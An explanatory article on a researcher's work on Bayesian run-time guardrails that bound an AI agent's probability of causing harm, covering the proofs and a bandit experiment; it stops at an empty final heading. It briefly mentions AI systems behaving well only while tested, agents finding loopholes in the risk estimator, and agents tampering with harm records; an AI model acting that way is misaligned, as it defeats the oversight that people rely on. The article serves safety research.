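# Esmeralda Whitammer (formerly Nikolay Malkin) on Bayesian bounds on harm and amortized inference for AI safety

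## Who is Esmeralda Whitammer, and what safety problem does this work address?

Esmeralda S. Whitammer is a machine-learning researcher at the University of Edinburgh who works on probabilistic inference, which means working out how likely each possible explanation of some data is. Whitammer's most direct contribution to AI safety is *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), written with Yoshua Bengio, Michael K. Cohen and four others. The paper concerns a safety check that runs before each action of an AI system and blocks the action if the chance of harm is too high. That chance depends on how the world works, which nobody knows for certain. The paper proves upper limits on the risk that hold despite this uncertainty, under stated conditions.

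Whitammer published as Nikolay Malkin until changing names in May 2026. Citations use the name on each paper, as Whitammer requests in *Papers and presentations*.

### Career and public statements

Whitammer trained as a pure mathematician, with a bachelor's degree from the University of Washington and a master's and doctorate from Yale, according to CIFAR, the Canadian research institute where Whitammer is a Fellow in the Learning in Machines & Brains programme. The 2021 Yale thesis is about motivic fundamental groups of curves, a topic between number theory and geometry. By then Whitammer had been publishing on machine learning for two years, mostly on mapping land cover from satellite images. Whitammer then worked as a postdoctoral researcher with Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, at Mila, the Quebec AI institute in Montreal, until May 2024. In July 2024 Whitammer became a Chancellor's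 Fellow at Edinburgh, a post roughly equivalent to assistant professor, and still held it in 2026, according to the staff page (University of Edinburgh, 2026). The paper on preventing harm came out in August 2024.

Whitammer's public statements about safety are mostly technical. In a research statement from the Mila years, Whitammer describes generative flow networks (GFlowNets), models that build an object step by step, as a path towards "inference machines that build structured, uncertainty-aware explanations for observed data". The statement does not mention catastrophe or control, but it is relevant to safety because a system that keeps several weighted explanations has some way to represent its own uncertainty.

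On 15 April 2025 Whitammer gave an hour-long talk at a workshop in Berkeley that the Simons Institute ran with IVADO, a Montreal AI research consortium. The programme, IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*, lists the talk as "Amortised Inference Meets LLMs: Algorithms and Implications for Faithful Knowledge Extraction", without an abstract. IVADO's write-up of the week, *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025), covers other speakers but not this talk. Amortized inference means training a neural network once to answer many inference questions quickly. "Faithful knowledge extraction" presumably means getting probabilities out of a language model that match what the model has learned.

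*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) addresses the problem that a language model's answer about several related facts can depend on the order in which it writes them. The method repeatedly resamples one variable at a time, conditional on the current values of the others. The samples settle into a distribution that is a compromise between all of the model's local judgements.

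Two other papers from 2026 focus more on failures than on methods. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) call a learned model of the world exploitable if it ranks one policy, or course of action, above another that actually does better in the real environment. They prove that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) study statistical programs, written by language models, that score well on fit to the data without defining a proper probability distribution over that data. Both results pose a difficulty for safety checks built from learned theories, because such checks would rely on world models and on scores for how well they fit.

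Whitammer does not appear to have published a personal position on how dangerous advanced AI is or what governments should do about it. The strong views on those subjects associated with the harm paper are Bengio's.

The author list also does not show who contributed what. The first three names (Bengio, Cohen, Malkin) are in alphabetical order, according to a footnote in the paper, and so are the last three. Whitammer's own publication list marks each of the first three with an asterisk, which usually indicates equal contribution in this field. In the revised version of June 2025, Whitammer's affiliations are Edinburgh and CIFAR, while four of the co-authors list LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to pursue this line of research. The conference version (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the proceedings of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in July 2025.

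### Why passing a test is not enough

Developers usually judge the safety of an AI system by testing it before release, including by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. A test can reveal a problem, but a clean result is much harder to interpret. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the post that announced the paper, calls such tests spot checks. They judge the whole system from a few cases, and the cases that matter may look different. Attackers may try something the testers never thought of. Bengio's largest worry is that a system could recognise a test and behave well while it lasts.

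Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated in detail over several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also discuss the inference that a self-driving car probably fails less than once per million miles if it has driven a million miles without a test driver stepping in. This inference is rough, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time. It also assumes that the roads stay the same, but human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them.

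More testing would tighten the first kind of estimate but could never cover every situation, because a modern AI system has an astronomical number of possible inputs. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* therefore proposes assessing safety at run time instead of at release. It argues that judging whether a particular action is safe in its context is more likely to be tractable than judging whether a system is safe in general, which may be impossible.

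The proposed mechanism is a guardrail that checks the actions of an agent, meaning an AI system that acts. Before the agent takes an action, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm. If that probability is above a threshold, the guardrail rejects the action and the agent has to choose another. In the paper's experiments, the run ends if the guardrail rejects every available action. The "oracle" of the title is the part that supplies the probabilities, and it only answers questions.

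A guardrail like this has to produce a trustworthy number quickly in every situation, including those unlike any in its data, but it doesn't have to foresee them all. Since the number depends on the account of the world used to calculate it, the guardrail needs a way to handle several accounts at once.

### A committee with one right member

The paper introduces its approach by imagining a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of how the world works. All the theories fit the available evidence equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. The committee has to decide whether an action is safe.

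The committee could average its members' estimates of the chance of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that four of five members put the chance at 1% and the fifth puts it at 60%. The average is 12.8%, so a committee that blocks anything above 20% lets the action through. If the fifth member is right, the committee has accepted a 60% risk. Using the highest estimate avoids this because one of the five members is right, so the highest estimate cannot be below the correct one.

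Real theories do not all fit the evidence equally well, and to handle that the authors use Bayesian statistics. A *theory*, written $\tau$, is a complete probabilistic hypothesis about how the observations, and harm, come about. Its *prior* $P(\tau)$ is the weight it has before any data arrive. Its *posterior* $P(\tau \mid D)$ is its weight after one takes the data $D$ into account, and Bayes' rule gives it:

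$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,P(D \mid \tau')}$$

A theory gains weight to the extent that it gave a high probability to what happened. Suppose two theories have equal priors and there are three observations. If one theory gave each outcome a probability of 0.5 and the other gave each a probability of 0.25, the data are eight times as probable under the first ($0.5^3$ against $0.25^3$), and the posteriors are 8/9 and 1/9.

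The *harm event* is a yes-or-no variable $H$ that equals 1 when the outcome violates the safety specification, which states what the AI must not do or bring about. Given a context $x$, which includes the proposed action, each theory gives a probability that $H = 1$. The committee's vote corresponds to the *posterior predictive*, the average of these probabilities weighted by the theories' posteriors. It has the same weakness as the vote, because a correct theory with a small posterior barely changes the average.

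Theories can differ on what counts as harm as well as on what an action will physically do. Two readers of a rule such as "do not deceive the user" might agree on every fact about a conversation and still disagree about whether leaving something out broke the rule. The authors treat this as part of the same problem, since an AI can also misinterpret a safety specification.

When the theories have unequal weights, though, using the highest estimate no longer works. Among thousands of theories, some far-fetched one will predict disaster from almost any action, so the AI could do nothing. The guardrail instead uses the estimate from the *cautious theory*, which is the one that maximizes posterior weight times predicted probability of harm. A theory with a posterior of 0.0001 that predicts certain disaster scores 0.0001, while one with a posterior of 0.1 that puts the risk at 30% scores 0.03.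 The guardrail therefore chooses the second theory and uses 30% as its estimate of harm. The paper's theorems give conditions under which an estimate chosen in this way, or by considering only the reasonably plausible theories, is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

The committee story assumes that at least one member is right, which statisticians call realizability. This is a substantial assumption about any list of theories that a computer could hold, though it sounds harmless in a story that stipulates it and whose members are wise people.

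### The research programme around the paper

The idea of judging an action by the plausible theory that predicts the most harm comes from Bengio's February 2024 essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. Bengio argues that ordinary training tends to settle on one explanation of the data when many others would fit just as well, and that the resulting system can be confidently wrong about something very important. Bengio's alternative is an AI that keeps track of all the plausible theories, with a prior that favours those with short descriptions, and refuses any action that even one of them predicts will cause major harm. The reasoning is that the correct theory is among the plausible ones, so if none of them predicts harm, the correct one doesn't either.

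The essay largely takes the first half of that sentence for granted. A correct theory might look implausible if it starts with a small prior or if an unlucky run of data counts against it. Much of the mathematics in the August paper addresses this gap by working out how much weight the true theory keeps as data come in, and what one can therefore guarantee about harm.

In May 2024, between the essay and the paper, Dalrymple, Bengio and fifteen others named the wider family of such approaches "guaranteed safe AI". They define such a system as having three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability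 of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation. The definition explicitly allows a distribution over world models in place of a single one.

Whitammer did not sign that position paper, but the harm paper fits its scheme closely. The weighted collection of theories is the world model, the harm event $H$ encodes the specification, and the bound on the probability of harm serves as the verifier for each action. The harm paper also inherits the scheme's most demanding requirement, that the world model should cover every future effect of the system that bears on safety.

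In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gave the programme a fuller design. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. One component generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions, with explicit uncertainty in both. The system is meant to help human scientists, help researchers build more capable AI safely, and act as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions. In the guardrail role, which is the setting of the harm paper, it would compute the probability of various harms from a candidate action and allow or block the action according to how much risk people are willing to tolerate.

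Bengio expects estimates of Bayesian probabilities to improve, and the safety bounds to tighten, as computing power increases, whereas in many accounts of AI catastrophe the danger grows with computing power. His expectation is plausible for the guardrail alone, but the agent it checks may gain computing power too. The harm paper's list of open problems includes an agent that learns to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

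Five of the harm paper's seven authors also signed the Scientist AI proposal, but Whitammer did not. The proposal and the paper share a practical difficulty, which is that exact posteriors are feasible only in toy settings, where one can list every theory and do the sums. For anything larger, the harm paper suggests amortized inference, and Whitammer had been publishing on methods for that, particularly GFlowNets, since 2022.

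## How can the risk of harm be bounded when the true theory is unknown?

Nobody can directly calculate the probability of harm under the true theory, $\tau^*$, because nobody knows which theory is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* therefore looks for an upper bound on this probability that one can calculate from the posteriors. It does so first for i.i.d. data (observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution) and then for data in general.

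The paper illustrates its setting with an agent that moves between states. Each observation records a state, the action the agent took there, the reward and the next state. The context $x$ is the current state $s$ together with a proposed action $a$. A theory can then give a probability of harm by combining how likely each next state $s'$ is with how likely that state is to count as harmful:

$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau) = \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s, a)\, P_{\text{harm}}(H=1 \mid s')$$

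Suppose there are only three theories, which have the following posteriors after some data and give the following probabilities of harm for one proposed action.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.0065 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.0600 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0450 |

The posterior predictive is the sum of the last column, about 0.11. The cautious theory is B, which has the highest value in that column, so a guardrail that relies on it puts the risk at 0.20. That estimate is no lower than the real risk if A or B is true, but if C is true, the real risk is 0.90 and both estimates are far too low.

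*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper in the Scientist AI programme, gives a guarantee about harm as the posterior assesses it, excluding harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data. By that standard the risk in the example is 0.11, whichever theory is true, whereas the bounds in the 2024 paper have to cover the case where C is true.

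### With enough i.i.d. data, the cautious theory is cautious enough

In the i.i.d. case, a theory is a probability distribution over single observations. The list of theories can be infinite, as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each theory must be a different distribution, and the true theory must be on the list with a prior probability above zero, an assumption called realizability.

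Under these conditions, the posterior probability of the true theory $\tau^*$ tends to grow relative to that of any other theory $\tau$. Each observation $z$ multiplies the ratio of the two posteriors by $P_{\tau^*}(z)/P_\tau(z)$. When the true theory generates the data, the average logarithm of this factor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is positive whenever the two distributions differ. The ratio therefore eventually grows without limit.

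With infinitely many rivals, that isn't quite enough, because at any moment there could be some rival that the data have not yet counted against. The paper therefore uses a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full modern proof. The theorem implies that if the true theory is drawn at random from the prior and then generates the data, the posterior concentrates on the truth with probability 1. Critics object that the theorem allows exceptions with a total prior of zero, and that the true theory might be one of them. On a countable list, this objection does not apply to a true theory with a prior above zero, because such a theory cannot belong to a set whose total prior is zero.

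By the paper's Proposition 3.1, with probability 1, the true theory's posterior tends to 1, and after some number $N$ of observations it is always the largest. The second part follows from the first because once the true theory's posterior stays above one half, no other theory's posterior can equal it.

The harm bound, Proposition 3.3, then takes one line. Write $h(\tau)$ for the probability of harm that theory $\tau$ gives in the current context, and $\tilde\tau$ for the cautious theory. After $N$ observations,

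$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tau^*)$$

The first inequality holds because the truth has the largest posterior. The second holds because the cautious theory maximizes the posterior times the probability of harm. Dividing by $P(\tau^* \mid D)$ gives $h(\tilde\tau) \ge h(\tau^*)$, so the cautious theory's estimate is at least the true risk. The same $N$ works for every context, because the context enters the proof only in the definition of the cautious theory.

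In the three-theory example, the proof covers the case where A is true, since A has the largest posterior. If B is true, the estimate is exactly right even though A still has the largest posterior, so the bound can hold before the proof's condition is met. If C is true, the bound fails. The second inequality, which holds at any time, still guarantees an estimate of at least $0.90 \times 0.05/0.30 = 0.15$, but this is far below the real risk of 0.90.

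The main weakness of this result is that it gives no value for $N$. The number depends on the particular run of data and on how closely the rival theories resemble the true one, and checking whether the data have reached it requires knowing which theory is true. Suppose, as a separate illustration, that a coin is fair and the only rival theory gives heads a probability of 60%. Starting from equal priors, it takes about 226 tosses for the average log-ratio to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the truth. If the rival puts heads at 51%, it takes about 23,000. The paper notes that assuming a uniform limit on how much these log-ratios vary could yield rates of convergence, but it does not derive any.

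More computing power can bring estimates closer to the exact posterior, and Bengio expects it to tighten the safety bounds. It does not solve this problem, because even an exact posterior can favour the wrong theory when there is little data, as it does in the example if C is true.

### Without i.i.d. data, the truth's posterior is still unlikely to collapse

An agent's observations are rarely i.i.d., because its earlier actions affect what it sees later and it changes its behaviour as it learns. For this case, the paper redefines a theory as a distribution over whole sequences of observations, so the probability of the next observation can depend on all the previous ones. It also drops the requirement that the theories differ. Two theories can now assign the same probability to every observation but different probabilities to harm, in which case no amount of data will change the ratio of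 their posteriors.

In this setting, the true theory may never become the most probable one. In one of the paper's examples, two theories disagree only about the first observation and treat all later ones as tosses of a fair coin. If the first observation favours the false theory, later observations cannot correct the mistake.

The paper therefore proves something weaker, which is that the truth's posterior probably never falls very far. The proof follows the quantity

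$$W_t = \frac{1}{P(\tau^* \mid Z_{1:t})}$$

where $Z_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ observations. $W_t$ is large when the truth looks implausible. By Bayes' rule, a new observation $z$ changes it to

$$W_{t+1} = W_t \cdot \frac{M(z)}{P_{\tau^*}(z \mid Z_{1:t})}$$

where $M(z)$ is the posterior predictive probability of $z$. To find the expected value of $W_{t+1}$, one multiplies each possible result by the true probability of $z$ and adds up. The true probability cancels the denominator, leaving $W_t$ times the sum of $M(z)$ over the outcomes that are possible under the truth. That sum is at most 1, so $W_t$ never rises in expectation. Mathematicians call a process with this property a supermartingale.

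For example, suppose the true theory gives a coin a 0.5 probability of heads, a rival theory gives it 0.9, and both have equal prior weight, so $W$ starts at 2. Heads lowers the true theory's posterior to about 0.36 and raises $W$ to 2.8. Tails raises the posterior to about 0.83 and lowers $W$ to 1.2. Since the coin is fair, the expected value of $W$ after the toss is the average of 2.8 and 1.2, which is 2 again.

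A process that never rises in expectation can still rise by luck. Jean Ville proved in 1939 a limit on how likely a large rise is. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) states Ville's inequality in the form that is useful here. For a supermartingale that is never negative and starts above zero, and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\left(\sup_{t} \frac{W_t}{W_0} \ge \frac{1}{\delta}\right) \le \delta$$

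In words, the chance that the process ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$.

The harm paper explains this by treating $W_t$ as the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Suppose an investor buys at $W_0$ and plans to sell if the price ever reaches 20 times that amount, which corresponds to $\delta = 0.05$. If the chance of this were more than 5%, the plan would return more than $W_0$ on average, even if the share became worthless in every other case. That would be an expected profit, which the share cannot offer, so the chance is at most 5%.

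Since $W_0$ is one over the truth's prior, growth by a factor of $1/\delta$ means the truth's posterior has fallen to $\delta$ times its prior. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior on the truth never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$ (Proposition 4.2).

Suppose that A, B and C each started with a prior of 1/3. With $\delta = 0.05$, the true theory's posterior has at least a 95% chance of staying at or above 0.0167 forever. The proposition also applies to C, whose posterior of 0.05 in the example is 15% of its prior. If C is true, the chance that its posterior would ever fall this low is at most 15%. A guardrail that has to work over many deployments cannot ignore a probability of about that size.

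The 95% probability applies to the whole run at once, which matters because a guardrail may have to check millions of actions. If the guarantee held with 95% probability at each step separately, the chance of a failure at some step could be much higher than 5%.

There is little room to improve the floor itself without further assumptions. The review *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls Ville's inequality "quite tight" in practice. The example of two theories that disagree only about the first observation shows that the bound in Proposition 4.2 is also tight. Suppose the truth has a prior of 0.01 and gives the actual first observation a probability of 0.05, while the rival gives it 1. The truth's posterior drops to 0.000505 and stays there, just above the floor of 0.0005 for $\delta = 0.05$.

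### Turning the floor into a bound on harm

The most direct way to use the floor is Proposition 4.3, which the paper calls the weak harm probability bound. As long as the truth's posterior is at least $\delta P(\tau^*)$, dividing that posterior by $\delta P(\tau^*)$ gives a number no smaller than 1. Multiplying the true risk by this number therefore cannot reduce it. Replacing the truth with whichever theory maximizes posterior times probability of harm cannot reduce it either:

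$$h(\tau^*) \;\le\; \frac{P(\tau^* \mid Z_{1:t})\,h(\tau^*)}{\delta P(\tau^*)} \;\le\; \max_{\tau} \frac{P(\tau \mid Z_{1:t})\,h(\tau)}{\delta P(\tau^*)}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds at every time and in every context. The cautious theory again attains the maximum, but the bound divides its score by the denominator instead of using its estimate of harm. In the example, the score is 0.06 and the denominator is 0.0167, so the bound is 3.6. This bound is true but gives no information, because a probability can never exceed 1.

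Dividing by $\delta P(\tau^*)$ makes the bound loose. In this example it multiplies every score by 60, so even if all of the posterior were on A, which puts the risk at 1%, the bound would be 60%. If the true theory were one of a million equally weighted theories, the factor would be 20 million. Only an action that is extremely safe according to every theory with appreciable weight could pass.

The stronger result avoids this division by using the floor only to decide which theories to consult. It considers the plausible set, which contains every theory whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. With the theories in order of decreasing posterior, $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$, theory $\tau_n$ is in the set if

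$$P(\tau_n \mid Z_{1:t}) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(\tau_m \mid Z_{1:t})$$

In the example, A's fraction is 1, because no theory ranks above it. B's is $0.30/0.95$, or about 0.32, and C's is 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the plausible set is A and B, and their highest harm estimate is 0.20. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.04 adds C to the set and raises the highest estimate to 0.90.

Proposition 4.4 shows that if $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the plausible set contains the true theory at all times. This follows because the floor keeps the true theory's posterior above $\alpha$, and the sum on the right-hand side never exceeds 1, so any theory whose posterior is above $\alpha$ is in the set.

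Once the truth is in the set, the highest estimate in the set cannot be below the true one. That is Proposition 4.5, the paper's main bound for data that are not i.i.d.:

$$P(H_t = 1 \mid Z_{1:t}, \tau^*, x_t) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \,\in\, \text{plausible set}} P(H_t = 1 \mid Z_{1:t}, \tau, x_t)$$

This restores the committee's rule of taking the highest estimate. Unlike the bound in Proposition 3.3, this one holds from the first observation and does not require the true theory to become more probable than the alternatives.

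With equal priors of 1/3 and $\delta = 0.05$, the guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.0167. C's posterior of 0.05 is well above that, so C is included in the set and the guardrail has to put the risk at 0.90. Setting $\alpha = 0.04$ gives the same answer here but weakens the guarantee from 95% to about 88%, because C could drop out of the set after more unlucky observations. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the guarantee is only about 70%.

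The guardrail's threshold limits the risk of each action it allows, while $\delta$ is the chance that the estimate of that risk is ever too low. If the threshold is 10% and $\delta$ is 5%, the chance that the guardrail allows a given action and that action causes harm is at most 15%.

This protection can make the guardrail too cautious. If A is true, the action has a 1% risk of harm, but the guardrail treats it as almost certain to cause harm until the data remove C from the plausible set. If A and C agree about everything the agent observes, the data will never remove C.

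### Where the plausible set comes from, and how to choose α

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) introduced this set in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* for a different purpose, which was to build an AI that copies a human demonstrator without doing anything the demonstrator would be very unlikely to do. Cohen is also the second author of the harm paper. The imitator keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and consults the ones in the plausible set. Its probability of taking each action is the lowest that any of those models assigns to that action. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

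The harm paper uses the highest probability of harm instead of the lowest probability of an action. It presents Proposition 4.4 as a variant of the earlier theorem. In that theorem, the true model of the demonstrator stays in the set with probability at least $1 - \alpha/P(\tau^*)$, in the notation used here. The earlier proof also relies on the fact that the reciprocal of the true model's posterior probability never rises in expectation.

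Cohen and colleagues also proved that their imitator's requests for help become rarer over time, a result with no counterpart in the harm paper. The requests become rarer because the expected sum of the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking is finite. The limit they prove is very loose, but the imitator did much better than that in a toy experiment. With about half a million models and $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, it asked for help about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps. The proof relies on the demonstrator's answers, which expose any disagreement between the models. A harm guardrail gets no such correction unless someone observes whether harm occurred or a trusted person demonstrates safe behaviour. The harm paper suggests such a mentor as a possible remedy for overcaution.

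Both papers also leave open how to choose $\alpha$. It has to be below $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory that is. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the truth's prior, but acknowledge that one has to estimate that prior and that they have no general advice on how to do so. With three equally weighted theories, the truth's prior is 1/3. With a prior that favours short descriptions, it depends on the length of the truth's description, which one would need to know before seeing the truth.

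Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) avoid this problem in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* by applying Ville's inequality to the ratio of the truth's prior to its posterior, which equals $W_t$ up to a constant. They keep every theory whose posterior is more than $\delta$ times its own prior. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this set also contains the truth at all times, and it can be constructed without knowing the truth's prior. In the three-theory example it gives the same cut-off of 0.0167, because the priors are equal.

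The harm paper does not use this set. A far-fetched theory with a tiny prior stays in it as long as the theory has predicted the data tolerably well, so a guardrail that used this set with a long list of theories would again block almost every action. By contrast, the plausible set drops theories whose posteriors are too small and can hold at most $1/\alpha$ theories, about 60 in the example.

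## How well does the bound perform, and what does it depend on?

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* tests its bounds in one small simulated game, where a computer can list every theory and calculate the posteriors exactly. Any problems in the results therefore come from the bounds themselves, not from badly estimated probabilities.

### The exploding bandit

The game is a bandit, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a random reward. There are ten actions, each described by ten features that are either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines which features count toward the reward. An action's average reward is the number of features it has that count, and each reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden lists is a theory, and all have the same prior. Every reward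 is evidence about the hidden list, and therefore about the other actions too.

If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The authors set the threshold at the average reward they expect the best action to have, which is about 4.1 by a rough calculation. An action with an average reward of 4 causes an explosion about 46% of the time, compared with 14% for an average of 3 and 2% for an average of 2. The agent more often chooses actions that it expects to give higher rewards, so it tends towards the dangerous ones. The authors intend this to mimic a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

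The paper compares four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. Each rejects an action if its estimate of the risk is above a limit $C$.

| Guardrail | Estimate of the risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true theory's estimate | Almost no deaths if $C$ is small enough, many at $C = 0.1$ |
| Posterior predictive | The weighted average over all theories | No deaths if $C$ is small, frequent deaths if it is larger, and generally less reward than with cheating |
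| Cautious theory | The cautious theory's estimate | Very conservative, like the plausible set with a low $\alpha$ |
| Plausible set | The highest estimate in the set | Depends strongly on $\alpha$ |

The cheating guardrail shows that even perfect knowledge of the risks does not prevent deaths if the limit is too high. If every action had a 10% risk, the agent would die in about 93% of 25-step episodes ($1 - 0.9^{25}$). Keeping the risk of death over a whole episode below 10% would require a limit of about 0.4% per step.

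With the plausible set, an $\alpha$ close to 1 leads to few rejections and many deaths. The extra risk increases reward up to a point, but at $C = 0.1$ the reward eventually falls because so many episodes end early. With an $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejects almost every action, so there are few deaths and little reward. At intermediate values, the guardrail performs about as well as the posterior predictive, sometimes doing better on both deaths and reward and sometimes worse on both. In this game, taking the highest estimate in the set has no clear advantage over averaging.

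Part of the reason is that all 1,024 theories have the same posterior before there are any data. The plausible set then consists of the first $1/\alpha$ theories in the program's tie-breaking order. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it contains ten arbitrary theories, which include the true one only about 1% of the time. With $\alpha$ at 1/1,024 or less, it contains every theory, so the guardrail has to allow for the possibility that every feature of an action yields reward. At $C = 0.1$ it would reject any action with three or more features. By the same rough calculation, in about 57% of episodes it would reject all ten actions at the first step, ending the episode before the agent had learned anything. The cautious-theory guardrail starts in the same way, because when all posteriors are equal, the cautious theory is the one that predicts the most harm.

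The authors also checked how often the plausible set's estimate is at least as high as the true risk. For this test, the agent chose actions at random, with no rejections or deaths. At larger values of $\alpha$, the estimate was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees. However, the guaranteed frequency is $1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$, which is negative once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001, so any result would exceed the guarantee above that point.

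For actions with a true risk of 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually gives an estimate that is too low, and the good overall record comes from less dangerous actions. A guardrail could therefore overestimate risk most of the time and still fail on many of the actions that are most important to block.

### The price of a small prior

The guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below $\delta$ times the true theory's prior. For a 95% guarantee in the bandit, $\alpha$ must therefore be below $0.05/1{,}024$, or about 0.00005. At that setting, the guardrail starts by consulting every theory and blocks most actions. The theorem guarantees little or nothing at settings that let the agent act freely.

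A realistic list of theories would make this much worse. Suppose the prior halves with every extra bit of description and the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, about 125 characters of plain text. Its prior is then $2^{-1000}$, and a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about $5 \times 10^{-303}$. The plausible set could hold up to about $2 \times 10^{302}$ theories, far too many to check one by one.

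Data can shrink the set faster than one might expect from these numbers. In the earlier illustration of a fair coin and a rival theory that puts heads at 60%, it took about 226 tosses to reach odds of 100 to 1 against the rival. Excluding a rival with the same prior from a plausible set with this tiny $\alpha$ would take about 34,000 tosses, but the number of observations needed grows only in proportion to the length of the true theory's description. Where data are plentiful and the rivals make different predictions, this requirement might be manageable.

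Rival theories that differ from the truth only about harm continue to hamper the agent greatly, because data cannot rule them out. The harm paper lists this among its open problems and gives no bound on how much such theories would hamper the agent.

### When every theory is wrong

So far the true theory has been on the list. The paper includes a small example of what can happen when it is missing or has a prior of zero. A coin is fair, but only two theories have nonzero priors, 1/2 each. One gives heads a probability of $p$, where $p > 1/2$, and the other gives heads a probability of $1-p$.

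If $p = 0.6$, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% theory by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. With a fair coin, this difference is a random walk that reaches every integer infinitely often. The posterior therefore never settles, and keeps shifting from almost entirely on one theory to almost entirely on the other.

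More data make this worse. After 100 tosses, a lead of 10 either way is quite ordinary and gives odds of about 58 to 1 in favour of a false theory. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 is just as ordinary, and the odds are about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1.

The harm bound can fail when the posterior does. Suppose heads means harm and $\alpha$ is 0.01. Whenever tails lead heads by at least 12, the plausible set contains only the theory that gives heads a 40% chance, so the guardrail underestimates the true risk of 50% by ten percentage points. That error may not matter much, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the error will be as small in other cases.

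The authors have a partial reply. They write that, with i.i.d. data, one can replace the true theory with the set of theories that have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, and the total posterior of that set tends to 1. In the coin example, both theories are equally close to the truth, so their total posterior is 1 from the start, and the result does not determine which will have the higher posterior.

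Even when a single theory is closest, it may be badly wrong about harm, because the divergence measures how well a theory predicts observations as a whole. Suppose each observation consists of a fair coin toss and, independently, a 1% chance of an accident. One theory is right about the coin but puts the chance of an accident at 0.01%. Another is right about accidents but puts the chance of heads at 70%. The first theory's divergence is about 0.036 and the second's is about 0.087, so the posterior settles on the first, which underestimates the chance of an accident by a factor of 100. If the data contain no record of harm, a theory's closeness to the truth does not directly measure the accuracy of its harm estimates.

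### Harm and the record of harm

When the data do record harm, the record may be wrong. A sensor can fail, a person can misreport what happened, or an agent can interfere with either. This makes it hard to tell a theory in which $H$ equals 1 when harm has occurred from one in which $H$ equals 1 when harm has been recorded, whether or not it occurred. The theories otherwise make the same predictions.

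As long as the record is accurate, both theories fit it equally well, and the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If the record ever fails, the data match the theory about recorded harm, so the posterior tends to shift towards that theory and away from the correct one. An agent that caused harm without leaving a record would produce evidence for the theory that no harm had occurred.

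The harm paper proposes to block the first such incident. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the plausible set very probably contains both theories until the record fails. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the record as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper. This is a sensible use of the plausible set, because here the posterior predictive could go wrong by giving the correct theory too little weight. But it requires a low $\alpha$, which made the guardrail block nearly everything in the bandit game, and a theory that can identify tampering before any has occurred.

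### What a wrong model means for planning

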